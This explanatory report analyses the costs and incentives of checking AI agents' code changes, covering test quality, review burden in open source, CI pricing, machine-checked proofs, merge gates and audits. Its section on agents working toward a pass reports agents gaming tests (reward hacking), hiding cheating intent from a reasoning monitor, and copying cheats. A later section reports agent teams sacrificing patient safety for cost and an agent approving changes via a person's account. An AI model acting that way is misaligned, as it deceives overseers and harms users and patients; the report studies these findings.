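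The tests that agents write don't look bad. In the Python files that Jhanglani and colleagues scanned, 85.4% of agents' assertions were strong, meaning they checked for a specific result, compared with 88.1% of people's. The scan couldn't classify 11.6% of agents' assertions, compared with 1.5% of people's, so the gap could disappear if a quarter of the unclassified ones were strong. Agents' files also covered more kinds of edge cases, such as empty or missing inputs, averaging 0.62 kinds per file, compared with 0.32 in people's.

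But a strong assertion can be wrong. If an agent wrongly believed that shipping was free only above 50 dollars, it could write a precise test that an order of exactly 50 dollars pays for shipping. The test would pass on code with the same fault, count as strong and cover an edge case, but it would fail if someone later fixed the fault. More tests of this kind don't help. Bhati reports that when Chen and colleagues told agents to write more tests, or fewer, the share of problems the agents solved hardly changed.

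Filtering generated tests helps more than producing more of them. Meta's TestGen-LLM, an older system that Bhati also describes, runs each generated test before recommending it. In an evaluation on Instagram's code, 75% of the generated tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that no earlier test had reached. A team that counted every generated test as added protection would have overestimated that protection about fourfold.

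*VeeReview* compared 1,454 pull requests from agents with people's pull requests from the same repositories. Contrary to the paper's hypothesis, agents left fewer changes without the right kind of evidence than people did.

| What changed | Matching evidence | Agents' changes without it | People's changes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A requirement | Signs that the change meets it | 64.8% | 74.0% |
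| Behavior of the whole system | End-to-end test | 56.8% | 70.1% |
| An interface | Integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| A module's logic | Unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% |

A language model judged the first three rows, and it agreed with human labels in only 4% to 60% of cases, below the 80% the researchers required. The two human raters hardly agreed with each other either. Agents link their work to a problem report far more often than people do (29.7% against 11.6%), so the model may have been rewarding tidy presentation.

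A fixed rule filled in the last row by checking which files had changed, so the wording of a pull request couldn't affect it. In that row, the difference between agents and people disappeared once the researchers adjusted for issue links, added tests and size. The safest reading is that agents' pull requests include about as many unit tests as people's, though the rule doesn't measure whether those tests would catch anything.

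### When the agent works toward a pass

Even good tests let through more wrong changes when an agent can keep trying until they pass. Suppose an agent gets a hard task right in one attempt out of 20, and the tests wrongly pass one in ten of its failed attempts. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, about 5 correct changes and 9 or 10 wrong ones pass, and the other 85 or so go back to a person. If the agent retries each task until the tests pass, all 100 tasks end with a passing change, but about 66 of those changes are wrong.

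In this example, retries alone let defects escape, without any cheating. Real agents learn from a failed test, which improves their odds. On a task they get right half the time, only about 9 in 100 passing changes would be wrong. The danger is greatest on the hardest tasks, where human attention would also be most useful.

Some agents cheat by satisfying the test without doing the task, and training can make this harder to see. When Baker and colleagues trained agents under a monitor that read their reasoning, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to (cited in Vaid, 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*).

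In Vaid's 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, the rate of cheating varied greatly with the setting. Each task had one faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and the instructions forbade cheating. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents who saw that a check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% did. Of 68 agents working alone who read one sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents in teams who didn't get that sentence and had no teammates' work to look at, 4 cheated.

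A merge gate built on such a test would accept only cheats and reject every honest change. Other agents would also see which changes get accepted.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. In the identity, the reviewer kept $m$ very low, but the visible record raised $f$ for the next change. Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so starting new sessions removes most of the carry-over.

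A company can't use these rates to estimate how often its own agents cheat, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and ordinary test suites don't consist of tasks that are impossible to pass honestly. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

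Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings that the test was faulty. In networks of 256 agents, 30% were cheating three rounds after the first wave when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. A team can make such warnings more likely by accepting a report of a bad test as a way to finish a task, but somebody then has to spend time reading the reports.

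## Who gains from skipped checks and who pays

An organization that skips a check saves the cost immediately, but customers, other companies or volunteers may bear the damage if a fault gets through. The result of the single-check rule depends on whose losses are included, and the people deciding whether to check have the most reason to count their own.

### How much checking a firm will choose

Suppose a firm spends $v$ minutes checking each change, at a cost of $k$ per minute. The faults that remain cause expected damage $D(v)$, and the firm bears a share $s$ of it through refunds, repairs, lost customers and legal claims. Its cost per change is

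$$k \times v + s \times D(v)$$

The first minutes of checking usually prevent more damage than later ones. A simple curve with this shape is $D(v) = D_0 e^{-av}$, where $D_0$ is the expected damage with no checking and $a$ measures how quickly checking reduces it. The firm keeps adding minutes until the last one costs as much as it saves the firm, which happens when $k = s\,a\,D_0\,e^{-av}$. Solving for $v$ gives

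$$v^* = \frac{1}{a}\,\ln\frac{s\,a\,D_0}{k}$$

The firm therefore checks less when its share of the damage falls or when checking becomes more expensive. If $s\,a\,D_0$ is no greater than $k$, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves, so the firm does none.

Suppose a change has a 2% chance of a fault that would do 10,000 dollars of damage, so the expected damage before any checking, $D_0$, is 200 dollars. Checking costs 1 dollar a minute, and $a$ is 0.1, so about every seven minutes of checking halves the remaining expected damage.

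| Share of damage the firm bears | Minutes of checking | Firm's cost | Outsiders' loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| 50% | 23 | $33 | $10 | $43 |
| 25% | 16 | $26 | $30 | $56 |
| 10% | 7 | $17 | $90 | $107 |
| 5% | 0 | $10 | $190 | $200 |

A firm that bears a quarter of the damage saves about 6 dollars per change by checking for 16 minutes instead of 30, but this costs outsiders an extra 22.50 dollars. Some of the saving may go to customers rather than the firm's owners, through lower prices or earlier features.

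Doubling the cost of a minute of checking also cuts checking from 30 minutes to 23, just as halving the firm's share of the damage does. Someone who sees only the minutes can't tell which has happened. But 23 minutes is the best amount for everyone if checking has become more expensive and the firm bears all the damage, and too little if outsiders bear half of it.

### When the budget stays fixed

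A firm can check too little even when it bears all the damage itself. Suppose it budgets 30,000 dollars a month for checking 1,000 changes. Agents then triple the number of changes, and nobody revises the budget.

| Situation | Changes | Minutes per change | Cost of checking | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 30 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Budget unchanged | 3,000 | 10 | $30,000 | $221,000 | $251,000 |
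| Budget tripled | 3,000 | 30 | $90,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |

If a firm spends ten minutes checking each change, an eleventh minute would cost 1 dollar and prevent about 7 dollars of damage. The firm doesn't pay for that minute because its budget dates from when there was less to check.

If a firm bears most of the damage from the checks it skips, it has budgeted badly, and showing managers the figures might be enough to fix that. Better figures won't help when outsiders bear most of the damage, because the firm is already acting in its own interest. The two cases can look identical from outside, since a firm with no budget limit that bears about 14% of the damage would also choose ten minutes of checking.

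Sometimes a firm can't quickly find more people who know the code, so it may do better to merge fewer changes. When 3,000 changes share 30,000 minutes of checking, one more change adds about 74 dollars of expected damage directly and another 74 by taking minutes away from the others. A change worth less than about 147 dollars should therefore wait. With full checking, any change worth more than 40 dollars would be worth merging.

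The situation at the company that told its engineers to double their pull requests looks more like diluted review than harm passed to customers. The company didn't limit AI tool spending, but the number of reviewers didn't keep pace. Its records don't show who bore the consequences of any faults, so this is only a plausible reading.

The burden of skipped checks can also shift between people inside a firm. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, point out that rewarding the number of pull requests gives credit to the people who submit them but not to those who check them. They describe one team in which six reviewers had 30 pull requests a day. A developer in such a team may bear almost none of the consequences of a careless change, even if the company bears all of them.

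### The case that unverified work becomes rational

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that AI will make work cheap much faster than people can learn to check it, and that firms will then find it profitable to use unverified work.

The argument starts by defining the cost of automating a task as the task's difficulty divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge. If computing power and knowledge both double, the cost falls to a quarter.

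The cost of verifying a task equals the verifier's wage multiplied by the time before an error would show, divided by the verifier's experience. A compiler reveals some errors in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to go wrong, and the verifier remains responsible all that time. Experience makes checking faster, but experts may charge more. If an expert needs half the time but earns three times as much, verification costs 50% more.

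A task is cheap to automate if an agent costs less than a person's wage, and affordable to verify if the verification budget covers checking it. Tasks fall into four zones depending on which of these conditions they meet. The software examples are illustrations that don't come from the paper.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Fixing a crash that a test can reproduce |
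| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Rewriting billing code whose faults may take months to appear |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Tracing a rare fault that is easy to confirm once found |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Deciding which product to build |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. The gap can understate the danger. If 60% of tasks are cheap to automate, 50% are affordable to verify, and 35% are both, the gap is only 10 percentage points, but 25% of all tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where tasks are cheap to automate but not affordable to verify. They acknowledge that risk depends on this zone rather than on the gap.

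The paper predicts that the gap will widen because computing power can keep growing, while people gain experience by doing the work. If agents take over the tasks that juniors learn from, fewer people will be able to check agents later. In the simplest version of the paper's model, halving the time people spend practicing eventually halves their experience and doubles the cost of verification.

Each firm chooses how much to verify but pays only a fraction of the cost that failures impose on society, represented by $s$ in the simple model. As this fraction falls toward zero, so does the firm's verification effort. Verification also produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use for free, which gives a firm less reason to pay for it. When firms verify less, they keep the savings from automation while everyone else bears much of the risk.

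### Do the premises hold for software?

The cost of producing code has clearly fallen, but not to zero. At the company that doubled its output, Claude Code alone cost about $19 per pull request. Catalini and colleagues assume that costs will keep falling but don't estimate how fast.

The claim that verification stays expensive is much weaker. In CRBugBench, the benchmark of AI reviewers, the best model's catch rate rose by about half in five months, to 71.9%. Testing can also shorten the time before an error shows. In the online shop, the invoice fault could take months to surface, but a test that ran the checkout and the invoice program together would expose it in minutes.

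Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as "execution" once it becomes measurable, such as passing a unit test. Under this rule, automation can never make the human part of verification easy, because each check a machine takes over stops counting as verification. The judgment they call scarce is what remains after all the automatic checks, and it may well stay scarce, but a firm's total spending on verification could still fall.

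Checking can also be much easier than producing, as the paper acknowledges. A person can safely use a protein structure or a mathematical proof from an AI system without knowing how the system found it, provided the result is easy to check. A crash fix is also easy to check if it comes with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. A rewrite that should leave all behavior unchanged is harder to check, because the checker has to think of every behavior that matters.

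The paper objects that automated verification creates false confidence because AI checks share blind spots with the agents they check. The simple model shows how this could do harm, for example when a firm that bears all the damage believes an AI check removes 90% of it, but shared errors mean it removes only 60%.

| Situation | Minutes of human checking | Remaining damage | Total, excluding the AI check |
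|---|---|---|---|
| No AI check | 30 | $10 | $40 |
| AI check, correctly judged | 21 | $10 | $31 |
| AI check, overestimated | 7 | $40 | $47 |

The AI check saves 9 dollars when the firm judges it correctly. When the firm overestimates the check, it cuts human checking so far that it would have been better off without the AI check. Shared errors make an AI check less valuable, but the net loss comes from trusting it too much. Catalini and colleagues represent the problem with a penalty that they assume, rather than estimate, to be much greater than one. The best model's 71.9% catch rate doesn't suggest that the check itself is worthless.

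Customers and reputation also limit how much damage a firm can pass on. Catalini and colleagues count reputational penalties, along with liability and insurance, in what failures cost a firm. In their model, a firm with more agents also invests more in verification, because it has more to lose. Growth in agents' work would therefore make firms stop checking only if failures also cost them little.

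Reputation works best for failures that customers notice and can trace to the firm, so it works badly for the shop's invoice fault. Suppose the shop overcharges 100 customers by 6 dollars each, and 20 complain and get refunds. If each complaint costs 10 dollars to handle, the shop spends 200 dollars on support but keeps 480 dollars from the other 80 customers, a net gain of 280 dollars unless the story spreads.

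Very little of the argument is based on measurement. The zones follow from definitions, and the widening gap follows from assumptions about computing power and practice. The claim that the gap is "structurally destined to widen" is too strong, because the paper's own policy analysis shows that better monitoring or training could narrow it. The paper only sketches its analysis of firms' incentives and leaves the full version for later.

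Catalini and colleagues take their measured evidence from other studies. For example, they cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding of a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This finding supports the claim that some juniors are losing practice, but it doesn't measure whether fewer people will be able to check agents' work later.

### When a volunteer pays

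Open-source software is a clear example of skipped checks harming someone other than the person who skipped them. A stranger who sends a pull request to a project bears almost none of the damage if it is bad. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, has to read it and loses that time even if the change never merges. In the model, a submitter whose share of the damage is near zero does no checking.

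Baltes and colleagues call this an externality, meaning a burden that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. They compare reviewers' time to a shared pasture, where each herder gains by adding another animal even though too many animals will use up the grass they all depend on.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 77.8% of 239 practitioners said that the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common, and 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. One respondent gave the example of a submission that saves its author ten minutes but takes up an hour of the reviewer's time.

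Reviewers still carry a burden when a change passes the automated tests. The survey asked how willing people would be to accept such a change without further explanation. For refactoring that claims to leave behavior unchanged, 52.3% were willing if a person wrote it and 19.7% if AI did. Rahman and colleagues caution that the wording and order of the questions probably exaggerated the difference. They call the work left to the reviewer "reviewability debt", which includes finding out what a change is for, whether anyone tested it and who will maintain it. The survey recorded opinions and didn't measure how many hours of work have moved from submitters to reviewers.

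In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels marked them as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed near that level until the data ended in July.

The burden is very uneven. Two projects received 42% of these pull requests, while half of the affected projects had fewer than five. If each took 15 minutes to handle, the worst-hit project lost about 114 hours and a typical affected project lost little more than an hour. These figures are minimums, because many maintainers close bad pull requests without labeling them.

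*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked for wider effects in 294 projects with more than 2 million pull requests and issues. It compared figures from 2025 onward with predictions based on earlier trends. The number of pull requests rose and the share that merged fell. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18.18% below the prediction, so a predicted rate of 50% would correspond to an actual rate of about 41%.

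The method attributes anything that changed in 2025 to AI, and it doesn't identify which pull requests AI wrote. A lower merge rate could mean that submissions are worse, or that tired maintainers now reject good work from strangers. In the second case, honest newcomers are among those harmed.

### What projects have tried

Many projects have responded with written policies on AI use. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, found that these policies aim to protect maintainers' attention and keep people accountable, while leaving newcomers a way to learn. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 of them. Of these, 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions, and 83.3% permit or encourage it. Most (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

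Disclosure seems to be a weak defense on its own. Contributors disclosed AI use in only 14% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected. This figure doesn't measure compliance with disclosure rules, since some of the projects may not have had one and maintainers may be more likely to flag work that hides its origin. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues that associates AI policies with more disclosure and richer discussion during review, but the policies may not be the cause. Disclosure also doesn't show reviewers whether a change works.

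Some projects punish or limit contributors instead. Of the 188 countermeasures that Hora and colleagues counted in the policies, 48.4% involved closing pull requests aggressively and 20.8% involved banning or blocking users. The Ghostty terminal project puts offenders on a public list that other projects can use. The Kilo Code project, which makes a coding tool, asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at once. Since June 2026, GitHub has let projects limit open pull requests from people without write access.

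Data from Raskin and colleagues suggest that bans and caps can only partly solve the problem. The 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 authors, and the median author had one. Blocking each author from every project after their first flagged pull request would have prevented at most 712 of them, or 40%. A cap of three would rarely affect someone who submits one. Both measures may still deter people, and they help against the few who submit dozens.

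Requiring evidence addresses the cause more directly, because it makes the submitter do some of the checking. Baltes and colleagues propose that all contributors, whether or not they used AI, should show how they tested their changes. For a bug fix, a machine can confirm that the new test fails on the old code and passes on the new. A submitter could have an agent write the test, but a reviewer would still start with better evidence. The proposal is sensible but untested, and Hora and colleagues say the effects of existing countermeasures are also unknown.

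The curl project, which maintains a data-transfer tool, stopped paying people for reporting security flaws in January 2026. The share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to between one in 20 and one in 30, according to Afroz and colleagues. If each report takes an hour to assess, the time needed to find one real flaw rose from about six hours to between 20 and 30.

By October, curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg reported that invented flaws had largely disappeared, according to Baltes and colleagues. Ending the bug bounty may have helped, but AI models also improved during those months, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more. Accurate reports written with AI kept arriving in large numbers. They identified real problems, but somebody still had to read them, and many were hundreds of lines long.

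Good reports can also waste time when they repeat each other. Different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs to the Linux kernel's security list, which Linus Torvalds called "almost entirely unmanageable". The tenth report of a flaw adds almost nothing, however valuable the first may be, and it still takes time to recognize as a duplicate. Better models alone won't solve this, because each person who runs one has little reason to check what others have already sent.

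Refusing pull requests from outsiders saves maintainers' time most reliably, but it also keeps out people who would have done good work. PocketBase, a database project, is temporarily accepting pull requests only from existing collaborators. Reviewers seem to prefer milder measures. When Rahman and colleagues asked about suspected low-effort AI submissions from newcomers, 55.6% of reviewers would ask the person to demonstrate an understanding of the change, and only 12.6% would close work that looked like unedited AI output. Afroz and colleagues warn of a "sustainability trap", in which projects protect their reviewers today by turning away newcomers who might have become reviewers later. The lower merge rate for one-time contributors fits this account, but it doesn't show that projects have lost future maintainers.

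## Prices, rules and norms that keep checking in place

A maintainer who asks for a test with every bug fix shifts some of the checking to the person who submits the fix. Similarly, on a larger scale, companies, platforms and governments can make a check cheaper for whoever decides whether to run it, make that person bear more of the loss from a missed fault, or require the check.

### Who pays for the next check

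Once a firm on GitHub has used up its monthly allowance, another 12-minute job on two-core Linux costs 7.2 cents. Metering gives the firm a reason to remove wasteful jobs, but it can also lead the firm to remove useful ones. Suppose a job prevents an average of 20 cents of damage per run, and the firm bears a quarter of that damage. Each run is worth only 5 cents to the firm, less than the 7.2-cent charge, so the firm drops the job, even though each run prevents almost 13 cents more damage than it costs. A firm on a flat monthly fee would keep the job.

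But a flat fee gives nobody much reason to look for waste. The provider eventually has to raise the fee or limit use, and a hard limit stops useful runs along with wasteful ones.

Free CI for public code is the most generous bundle. GitHub valued the minutes that public projects used in 2025 at about 184 million dollars, or 1.6 cents a minute. Yet about 18% of the merged agentic pull requests that Cynthia and colleagues examined had run no checks, even though standard machines were free for those projects. Free CI is not enough to ensure that changes are checked, probably because someone still has to write the tests and investigate the failures. The offer also depends on GitHub's paying customers. If agents doubled the use of public CI, GitHub would be giving away about 184 million dollars' worth of additional minutes a year at the same prices.

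A company's managers can charge the cost of checks to the team that runs the agents. In the example bill for an agentic pull request, tokens and the sandbox cost $5.72, while CI and review cost $29.32. A team that pays only for its agents has a reason to submit any change it values at more than $5.72. If the team pays the whole bill, it has a reason to submit only changes it values at more than $35.04.

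A team that pays for each test run and each hour of review can lower its bill by asking for less of both. A fixed charge per pull request, higher for large changes and risky code, removes that incentive because the team pays the same however thoroughly others check its work. There seems to be no published study of whether such charges improve quality.

A company can also let the verification budget grow with its spending on agents. This is better than a fixed budget, but it goes wrong when agents get cheaper. If the price of an agent's work halves and the number of changes doubles, spending on agents stays the same, so the verification budget does too, and each change gets half as much checking. Tying the budget to the number of changes solves this, although the company may not find enough reviewers to spend it on.

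Some checks are too expensive for one team but worthwhile for several. Suppose a realistic copy of the live system costs 480 dollars a month to maintain, and ten teams would each save 100 dollars a month by testing on it. No team would build it alone, but together they would gain 520 dollars a month. A central team can provide shared checks like this, as Uber does with its merge queue. That team's budget is easy to cut, because the savings appear in other teams' accounts. One team's agents can also fill the shared queue and delay everyone else's results.

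### Proof: expensive once, cheap to repeat

Growth in the number of changes strains most verification budgets, but it helps checks that cost a lot to set up and little to repeat. If a check costs $F$ to set up and $c$ for each change, its cost per change over $n$ changes is

$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

A checking method with a set-up cost of $F$ and a cost of $c$ per change becomes cheaper than an alternative costing $c'$ per change once the number of changes $n$ exceeds $F/(c'-c)$. If set-up costs 5,000 dollars, each change costs 5 dollars to check, and the alternative costs 25 dollars per change, that takes 250 changes. A team making ten changes a month would reach that number in about two years, and a team making 100 a month would reach it in two and a half months.

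In machine-checked proof, someone writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and then a proof that the program meets it for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker examines every step of the proof and rejects any that are invalid, so nobody has to read the proof, even if an agent wrote it. Someone does have to read the specification, because the proof checker can't determine whether it describes what people wanted.

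In the most ambitious recent example, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) worked with Anthropic's Claude Code to prove properties of xv6, a small teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. They proved, for example, that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the screen can show only that text or one of several listed errors, regardless of how the processor cores interleave their work or when the power fails. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

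The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, but the theorem's meaning depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus a standard model of the processor. About 3,000 of those lines describe memory, devices and the disk's initial contents, and 1,591 state the property being proved. The definitions are far shorter than the proof but still demanding to read, and they have deliberate gaps. A system that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem, and the proof doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another.

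A proof can also be correct about a model that doesn't match the real machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model with an emulator and two RISC-V processors and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their model assumed that the disk always handled requests in order, but the emulated disk could reorder them. They had to correct the model and then repair the proofs.

The xv6 project's Claude subscriptions cost less than 3,000 dollars over 102 days, not counting rented machines. This is a bundled price and probably understates the resources used. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates economics research into the proof language Lean, calculates that its own tokens would have cost about 16,400 dollars at OpenAI's rates, although a 200-dollar monthly subscription covered them. At those rates, the tokens recorded for xv6 would have cost roughly 105,000 dollars. The two projects used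 different companies' models, so these figures are comparable only to an order of magnitude.

The subscription price also excludes the researchers' time. They wrote 6,058 prompts and designed the main abstractions themselves. If each spent half of every working day on the project at 100 dollars an hour, their time cost about 58,000 dollars.

Repeating the proof after a change took much less effort. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated it for 26 new versions of xv6, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, partly because the new code added a check that changed the specification as well as the proof. Updating a proof therefore takes little time unless the change alters the program's intended behavior, in which case it can take many hours.

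Smaller projects report low prices for the proofs themselves. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in a benchmark at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. *Vero* (2026), which tests agents on whole repositories, found that the best setup cost $106 per fully verified repository and the others $182 to $464. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates a few dollars per line of code. However, the benchmarks supply the specifications. For customers' code, someone has to write them from scratch, and the VeriContest team says it doesn't yet know how well its result carries over to that code.

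Agents can write specifications too. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average of 62 cents and 28 minutes per program, and contrasts this with a project in which people spent five months specifying and verifying one parser. The programs differ, so this isn't a measured saving. As with tests, an agent may also derive the specification from faulty code. If an online shop's code wrongly charges for shipping on orders of exactly 50 dollars, the agent may copy that error into the specification and then prove that the code meets it.

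Cost pressure is likely to affect human review of specifications before it affects the proofs. The cryptography project warns that agents may add unsound assumptions or weaken the goal, and calls careful human review of theorem statements essential. The EconCSLib project has finished its machine checks for a group of papers but not what it calls the expensive part, having a person confirm that the statements match the originals.

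### Gates that can stop a change

A mandatory merge gate prevents an author in a hurry from deciding alone to skip a check. An author who is free to skip it weighs the time and money it takes against their own share of the loss if the code is faulty. The gate requires the author to pass the check or ask for an exception, which takes time and leaves a record.

A gate works only if it can stop a change. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the change, from an effective gate, which ties the decision to a point of enforcement. A team can test which it has by submitting a harmless change that should fail and seeing whether it merges. Many agentic pull requests have been merged with failed checks, which suggests that many open-source gates are advisory.

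The settings can also leave gaps. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that agents in these workflows have read-only access by default, and separate jobs with limited permissions make any changes. But this protection doesn't cover custom jobs or workflows that give an agent direct write access.

Under cost pressure, teams can keep a required check in place but make it less thorough. If a rule requires one approval, a reviewer can satisfy it by approving without comment after ten seconds. Teams may also remove slow or flaky tests from the required list, and the remaining tests will then pass more often but catch fewer problems.

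### Gates tiered by risk

Giving every change the same review wastes attention on low-risk ones. Suppose a team has 10,000 minutes to review 1,000 changes. Without review, the expected damage is 20 dollars for each of 900 changes and 2,000 dollars for each of the other 100. As in the earlier model, every seven minutes or so spent reviewing a change halves its remaining expected damage.

| Policy | Minutes per low-risk change | Minutes per high-risk change | Remaining damage |
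|---|---|---|---|
| Same review for all | 10 | 10 | $80,000 |
| Review by risk | 5 | 55 | $12,000 |
| Review by risk, with 5 high-risk changes mislabeled | 5 | 55 | $18,000 |

Sorting changes into risk tiers removes most of the damage without extra reviewers, but mislabeling one in 20 high-risk changes as low-risk raises the remaining damage by half. Authors have an incentive to describe their changes as routine to avoid a wait, and managers have an incentive to widen the lowest tier to shorten the queue.

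It is safer to assign tiers by what the code can damage than by how likely it is to be wrong. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that a pull request's history did little to predict whether it would later need repair, whereas a team usually knows which files handle payments. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without treating success in one class as evidence about another, and keeping some approval requirements permanently. The Claude Code team's rule that certain parts of the code always need a person's approval has the same purpose. Anthropic hasn't published defect rates by tier, so the arithmetic supports this approach more strongly than the field evidence does.

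### Error budgets

An error budget, an idea from Google's practice for running large services, directly limits how much a service may fail. If a team promises that its service will work 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 130 minutes in a 90-day quarter. Once the team has used those minutes, it stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

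This changes the trade-off because failures can now stop the team from releasing. The limit also applies to total downtime, so the downtime allowed per change falls automatically as agents produce more changes. Suppose each incident at Honeycomb had stopped the whole service for five minutes. The company's quarterly average of 18.5 incidents in 2024 would have used 93 minutes, within the budget. The 53 incidents in the second quarter of 2026 would have used 265 minutes, twice the budget, even if each change was as reliable as before.

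Most of the evidence for error budgets comes from companies describing their own practice, so it can't separate the effect of the rule from the skill of the engineers using it. The budget also counts only the failures it measures, so the shop's invoice fault would use none of it, because the service never goes down. The rule is weakest when a launch matters most, since the managers who can enforce a halt can usually also waive it or lower the reliability target.

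### A different person, and a named one

Requiring someone other than the author to approve a change helps because the second person has less to gain from merging it. Agents make it easy to meet this rule without an independent check. Developers can approve the work of agents they started themselves, or an agent can approve changes through a person's account, as happened at Bashi AI.

Separating duties is also expensive for small teams, and some rules allow for this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets security requirements for cloud providers, online marketplaces, search engines and similar services. In it, the Commission acknowledges that very small firms may find it hard to separate conflicting duties, and lets them consider closer management oversight or more monitoring and logging instead. This concession is sensible for a firm of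 three people, but not for a large firm that has replaced its reviewers with agents.

Even with several reviewers, everyone may assume that somebody else is checking the work as a whole. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) reported that teams of agents sometimes behave less safely than one agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether diffusion of responsibility explains this gap.

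In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. They repeated this comparison with different models, running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

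The team built with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in the test, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behavior alone or in one team task therefore poorly predicted its behavior in another team task.

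Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap, whether programmers reviewed each other, the manager reviewed everyone or dedicated reviewers did the work. Asking reviewers to focus on safety didn't reliably help either, nor did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for it. The table shows estimated gains over the ordinary team on the sepsis task, averaged across models.

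| Arrangement | Gain in share of cases caught | Part of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, and was responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification the manager wrote before dividing the work. The last column comes from records of whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in ordinary teams did these things less often. The document seems to have worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious.

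Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy on both tasks, but it closed only part of the recommender gap for Opus 4.6. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility was weaker on the recommender task, where the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models came from Anthropic, and another model labeled the behaviors, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

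The result matters for verification budgets because a lead is already on the team, while reviewing all eight modules adds eight reviews. It is also consistent with the shop's fault, which nobody would find by reviewing the checkout alone. A company can reasonably apply the idea by making one person responsible for checkout and invoices together, though the experiment involved no people.

Jarmak adds that people should be held responsible only for what they can control. Someone responsible for 1,000 changes a month would need 250 hours to spend 15 minutes on each. Without the time to investigate and the power to stop a release, that person mainly serves as someone for the company to blame.

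### Audits and insurance

An audit can check a sample of changes afterwards to see whether people followed the rules. If 5% of changes skipped a required check, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of changes, so the extra changes agents produce don't make this kind of audit much more expensive.

Deterring an individual is harder. If skipping a review saves $25 and auditors examine 1% of changes, the penalty has to exceed $2,500 to make skipping unprofitable. If the number of changes triples and the auditors can't examine any more than before, it has to exceed $7,500. An audit of approvals can also confirm that someone clicked a button without showing whether they looked at the code.

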